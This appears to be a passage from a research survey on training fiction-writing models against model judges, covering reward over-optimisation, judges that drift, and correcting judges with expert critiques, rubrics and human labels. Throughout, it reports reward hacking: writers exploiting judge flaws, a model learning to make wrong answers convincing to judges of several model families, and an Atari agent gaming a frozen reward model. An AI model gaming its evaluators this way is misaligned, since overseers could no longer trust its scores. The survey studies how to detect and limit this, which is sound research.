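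### What a rise in a model-judged score can establish

If the judge stays fixed, a rising score shows only that the writer is learning to produce what the judge rewards, which could be better plots, longer scripts or text that exploits a flaw in the judge.

If the judge is changing too, a rising score is even weaker evidence that the output has improved. Wu and colleagues had their judge re-score answers from the original, untrained model. After two rounds of judge training, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the model that wrote the answers had not changed. In a self-judged series, a similar increase could be mistaken for a better second season. A developer can check for this by having the latest judge re-score some old episodes.

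Rewards based on comparisons within a group always average one half, so they can't show whether the writer is improving. To find out, Motwani and colleagues had to compare the trained model's stories with the original model's.

Using a different model for the final evaluation is better than reusing the judge from training, but a model can also learn to fool judges that weren't used in its training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without working through the steps, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. During training, the share of its answers that it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy didn't improve. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers than before. When all three families had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones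 passed, up from 44%.

Zhou found that the problem was much smaller when the model was allowed to reason and answered most questions correctly, since there were fewer wrong answers to make convincing. It almost disappeared when the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. That remedy depends on each question having one right answer. A judge could write its own ending to a story before reading someone else's, but a difference between the two wouldn't show that the other ending was wrong.

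For fiction, the comparable danger is that a story could appeal more to models in general without appealing more to people. Żatuchin's results on product descriptions make this plausible. Agreement among GPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, GPT-5.2 and human annotators preferred the trained model's stories at similar rates, though on different sets of prompts. GPT-5.2 was evidently a reasonable guide to whether the model had improved over its starting point. The annotators read stories from only one stage of training, so their judgments can't show whether the last few hundred steps helped, or how long GPT-5.2 would have remained a good guide if training had continued.

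## Experiments that keep correcting the judge with outside feedback

A developer can pause training at intervals, have someone outside the loop grade the writer model's newest stories, and use those grades to correct the judge. Outside grades take time and money, so it matters how many a loop needs. Researchers have mostly studied this using a large model as the grader instead of a person.

### How far a writer can follow an imperfect judge

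Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

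The gold score rose at first and then fell. To measure how far the writer had moved, they took the average of log(p/p₀), the drift term that the usual training penalty subtracts, and called its square root d. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how much the judge helps near the starting point, and b reflects how quickly that help wears off. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain in quality from best-of-N peaks at 1 standard deviation when the judge chooses from about 150 drafts, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

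Larger reward models let the writer be optimized further before quality fell. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the judges did little better than guessing, and training on the same labels four times made no difference. The penalty for drifting worked like stopping early. It could prevent the decline in quality but didn't raise the highest quality the writer reached. Quality also declines under methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

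### Why a judge fails on the work it brings about

Normally distributed errors in the judge's scores reduce the gain, as in the earlier best-of-N calculation, but they never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the writer producing work unlike anything the judge learned from.

For example, the better stories by the original writer may have had more imagery than the worse ones. A judge trained on them learns to reward imagery, and the writer responds by adding more, until every sentence has a metaphor. No pair in the judge's training data contained a story like that, so the judge never learned to stop rewarding more imagery. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports the same result in Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it, the player's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in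 the game plummeted.

A developer can partly correct for this without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the judge on the old comparisons, with more weight on texts that the current writer is likely to produce. This clearly improved results on summaries and chat. It may work less well for long stories, because small changes in each token's probability multiply into enormous differences in weight, and because reweighting can't add kinds of stories that the old comparisons lacked.

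The more direct remedy is to collect new labels. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what that would achieve. Suppose the developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new judge at the start of each. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Fresh feedback therefore adds b × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, so each early correction adds more than a later one. The researchers didn't test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

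More labels on the original writer's work would add little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the gain from M comparisons has an upper limit that grows only with the square root of log M, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution improves at that rate. They also had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained small judges on them. The best gain the judges could deliver followed this curve closely, although for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 would raise it by only 29%.

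The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about which answers are good. Collecting labels on answers from a writer that has already improved breaks this assumption, so the limit may not apply to repeated correction. Aouad and colleagues leave that case and tests with human preferences to future work.

### An expert for a small model's stories

Ye and Benton tried repeated correction on fiction. Qwen3-8B graded its own short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. Opus critiqued each story and then scored it out of 100. The researchers prompted it to insist on coherence and sound technique and to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so its feedback partly reflected human taste.

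To find out how much training could achieve, the researchers first trained the writer directly on Opus's scores. The average score rose by 39 points over roughly 100,000 or more graded stories. Further training made the output too repetitive, and the researchers chose when to stop based on how similar the stories had become. Opus graded each story individually, so even a developer with unlimited expert scores would need a separate check on variety.

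When the copy of Qwen graded with the same instructions, the writer achieved only 8% of that gain, about 3 points, before Opus's scores began to fall. Even this figure is a little high, because Ye and Benton used Opus to find the best point to stop training, and a developer relying on the self-judge alone would probably have trained past it.

### Correcting the judge with a rubric

Ye and Benton's cheaper method leaves the judge's parameters alone and changes its instructions:

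1. The current writer produces new stories, and Opus critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. Opus reads ten stories alongside its own gradings and Qwen's, and writes a rubric aimed at Qwen's blind spots. It does this 20 times with different samples.
3. Qwen grades 800 other stories with each rubric. The researchers keep the three rubrics that best match Opus's view of which stories on the same topic are better, and average their scores.
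4. The writer trains on those scores for 50 steps, with six gradings per story to reduce noise.
5. Opus grades 100 of the new stories. If its scores have held up, training continues. If they have clearly fallen, the process starts again from the first step.

This recovered up to 35% of the possible gain, or about 14 points, with around 3,000 expert gradings. Most of the gradings were used to choose between rubrics and check for a decline. Almost all the improvement came by the end of the first correction. In later rounds, Qwen gave nearly every story a high score, even with a new rubric, and its agreement with Opus never returned to its original level.

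Showing the judge five of Opus's gradings as examples worked worse than giving it a rubric. Separate examples for each topic did about as well as the rubrics but used about 5,000 gradings, and by the end of one of those runs the stories had grown extremely long and switched languages. It made no difference whether Opus graded random stories or the ones that were hardest for Qwen to grade.

The third step relies on a simple approximation. A small training step makes each story more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is the judge's score minus the average for that topic. The expected change in the expert's score is then

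change ≈ step size × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

If the expert scores two drafts 60 and 40 and the judge's advantages are +5 and −5, the average product of score and advantage is (300 − 200)/2, or +50, so training should help. If the judge ranks the drafts the other way round, the average is −50. Agreement with the expert was useful for choosing between rubrics, but the approximation was too optimistic. It usually predicted improvement even while Opus's scores were falling, perhaps because a story's quality can drop sharply if it becomes incoherent or far too long.

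### Retraining the judge on critiques

Changing the judge's parameters worked much better. Ye and Benton trained Qwen to reproduce Opus's complete gradings, including the critiques. Every few hundred steps, they collected new gradings of the writer's latest stories and retrained the judge. The table compares the methods. The figures of 150,000, 7,500 and 50,000 are estimates from the ratios Ye and Benton give.

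| Judge used in training | Expert gradings | Share of the 39-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus itself | about 150,000 | 100% |
| Qwen with the original instructions | only to find the stopping point | 8% |
| Qwen with updated rubrics | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Qwen with examples for each topic | about 5,000 | about 35% |
| Qwen retrained on critiques, small batches | about 7,500 | about 80% |
| Qwen retrained on critiques, large batches | about 50,000 | 100% |

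A small amount of retraining at the start made the judge worse, so the method needs at least a few thousand gradings before it helps. The rubric is therefore the better choice for a developer who can collect only a few hundred.

The judge needed critiques as well as scores. When the researchers trained it to predict only Opus's scores, using as much data as in the table's last row, the writer began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every correction. A score of 58 could mean that the ending is a cliché, the dialogue is stiff or the plot makes no sense, and the judge has to infer which. A critique identifies the fault, so the judge has a better chance of recognising it in a different kind of story. However, the judge trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the score-only judge produced just a number, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning at the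 time of grading.

In another version, the researchers showed Qwen one of Opus's critiques as a hint and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the hint and trained the judge on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gain, even when the hint left out Opus's score. That is encouraging for human critics, who find it hard to give consistent scores but can usually explain what they disliked.

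### Why over-optimisation was hard to reverse

Ye and Benton checked for over-optimisation so often because they found it difficult to undo. Even a corrected judge can reward only what the writer still produces. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point: a judge's errors are hard to correct with feedback once the writer stops producing varied alternatives.

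Suppose the old judge gave higher scores to stories that end with a moral, and the writer now leaves out the moral only 1% of the time. Ye and Benton's training compared eight stories on each topic. Only about 8% of these groups would contain a story without a moral. In the other 92%, the corrected judge would have no such story to reward.

Starting again with a new writer avoids this. A fresh copy of the original Qwen achieved the full gain when trained against judges from the second and third rounds of correction, but not against the first-round judge, which had learned only from the original writer's stories. All the judges agreed with Opus about equally well on the original writer's work, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training. This is strong evidence that a judge needs to learn from the kinds of story that a writer produces as it trains. A test on the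 original writer's stories therefore can't show which judge will remain reliable as training continues.

### What a model expert leaves untested

Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the result, and no people graded the stories. The 39-point gain therefore measures how much better the stories suited Opus, and some of it could reflect a preference for model-written prose that models seem to share. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data could differ noticeably.

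Opus is also more consistent than a group of human experts would be. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied by only 4 or 5 points. A judge learning from several people would have to reconcile conflicting opinions of the same ending, and might need many more critiques.

Still, the numbers allow a rough estimate of the time and money needed. If a person took 15 minutes to read a story and write a critique, 150,000 critiques would take 37,500 hours, or about 19 years of full-time work. The 7,500 in the table would take 1,875 hours, a little under one year. If each critic instead watched a 22-minute episode and spent another 15 minutes writing the critique, 7,500 critiques would take 4,625 hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $230,000, which many television companies could afford. Training would also have to wait for the critics, since ten people would need about a week to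 produce the 1,500 story critiques for one update.

A stronger model may need less outside feedback. Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for research experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Haiku's own grading recovered 39% of the possible gain, and rubrics did no better. Qwen's own grading had recovered 8% on stories. Retraining the judge recovered all of the gain with a tenth of the expert gradings. But the task changed along with the model, so the result doesn't establish that a larger model would judge its own fiction better.

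### A judge trained by screenwriters

A judge can also learn from outside feedback before the writer's training begins. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from professional screenwriters in this way. The task was to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, which is closer to writing the next scene of a series than the tasks in most short-story experiments.

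The screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations but didn't explain their choices. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyze each pair twice, swapping the order of the continuations, and kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which it agreed with the screenwriters both times. Their judge, built on Qwen2.5-32B, first learned to imitate the analyses of those pairs. It then trained on the remaining pairs, and on extra pairs where several leading models agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

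On 500 new pairs, the judge matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini. An ordinary reward model that output only a score reached 54.1%, barely better than guessing. That score seems low beside the result of LitBench's much smaller reward model, but LitBench had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs. LitBench's judge got worse when it wrote out reasons, so whether reasoning helps may depend on the quality of the reasons in the training data.

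It is hard to tell how much of the judge's preferences came from the screenwriters. Keeping only the analyses that matched their choices favours pairs on which Gemini's choices already matched theirs, and the added pairs reflect preferences that models share. The paper's appendix also says the preference data came from machine annotations, which doesn't fit the main text.

A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, already trained on a large collection of fiction, wrote the stories. During reinforcement learning, the program picked one story from each group at random, and the judge marked every other story in the group as better or worse than that one. People then compared the results for 300 new prompts.

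| Trained writer compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained with the ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The writer trained with the ordinary reward model also lacked another of the researchers' changes, which gave extra weight to approved stories generated with low confidence and rejected stories generated with high confidence. When the researchers removed that difference, people still preferred the writer trained with the new judge 62.7% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a judge can be wrong in almost a third of cases and still improve a writer by human standards. But the judge was never updated during training, so the experiment can't show how long the improvement would have lasted or whether new comparisons would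 have extended it.

### Two judges for very short texts

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of judge for a seven-billion-parameter writing model. The texts were Chinese greetings, such as good wishes for a festival or an operation, so the comparison provides little evidence about plot.

For one judge, a team of model agents produced the training data. One agent listed a greeting's strengths and another its weaknesses, a third weighed the two lists, and a fourth checked the verdict. For a greeting that wished someone an operation as gentle as a spring breeze, the first agent listed the poetic image as a strength, and the second listed making light of surgery as a weakness. The researchers trained the judge, a reward model, on 7,896 pairs labelled this way. In a test, the team approved every greeting when it lacked the agent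 for weaknesses, and only 7% of the good ones when it lacked the agent for strengths.

The other judge was a language model that followed a set of instructions. A second model wrote subtly bad greetings, and the system revised the instructions whenever the judge missed one or disagreed with known labels. The researchers then tested both judges on 2,000 greetings, which they had labelled good or bad according to how often people had clicked on and copied them. The agent team was right 87.6% of the time and the instructed judge 85.5%.

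Trained evaluators separate from the research team then graded the writers' greetings. They rated 57.6% of the original model's greetings for common occasions as acceptable. Imitating good examples raised this to 90.0%. Training with the instructed judge, without the examples, raised it to 95.0%, and imitation followed by training with the reward model raised it to 94.6%. That last difference is too small to mean much, but the evaluators' average creativity scores favoured the instructed judge more clearly, by 2.65 to 2.42 out of 3. The instructed judge was also easier to use, because training with the reward model failed to converge unless the writer had first imitated examples.

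In both cases the human input was mainly clicks and copies that the researchers had collected beforehand. Such labels are cheap, like the readership counts Xia and colleagues used to reduce annotation costs, but neither judge received new human feedback as the writer changed.

### Readers in the loop over several rounds

No published experiment appears to have had people read complete stories and correct a judge over several rounds, and then measured whether the stories improved. A few projects come close in different ways.

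Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from people's conversations with chatbots and used it to reject replies it scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, which measured engagement rather than quality, conversations became up to 70% longer and more people came back. The researchers planned to keep retraining the chatbot and the reward model alternately on the latest conversations, but had not yet done so.

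In the forum post *Evaluating LLMs on creative writing via reader usage, not benchmarks*, the developer of narrator.sh describes a fiction website that publishes novels chapter by chapter and uses readers' ratings of earlier chapters to adjust how its AI system writes later ones. The post doesn't show that later chapters improved. That would be hard to prove, because later ratings come mostly from readers who liked the earlier chapters.

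*Nano* (2022) describes a cycle in which a model generates text, a person labels it, and the model trains on the labels before generating more. The method is meant to steer text towards a chosen attribute with very few examples, which is a narrower task than learning what makes a story good.

The most informative comparison still comes from early work by Ziegler and colleagues on sentence-long continuations of book passages. People judged only the original model's continuations in one arrangement, and kept judging the current model's continuations as it trained in another. The two gave similar results, and 10,000 or 20,000 labels did no better than 5,000. The source of the labels mattered more, as people preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on a review-sentiment classifier's scores 77% of the time.

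This seems to conflict with Ye and Benton's finding that a judge fails if it has seen only the original writer's stories. The results probably differ because the early model had little room to drift. It wrote only a sentence at a time under the usual penalty for drifting, while Ye and Benton's writer produced 1,000 words with no such penalty. A writer of whole episodes would have even more room to drift, so it would probably need fresh judgements more often.
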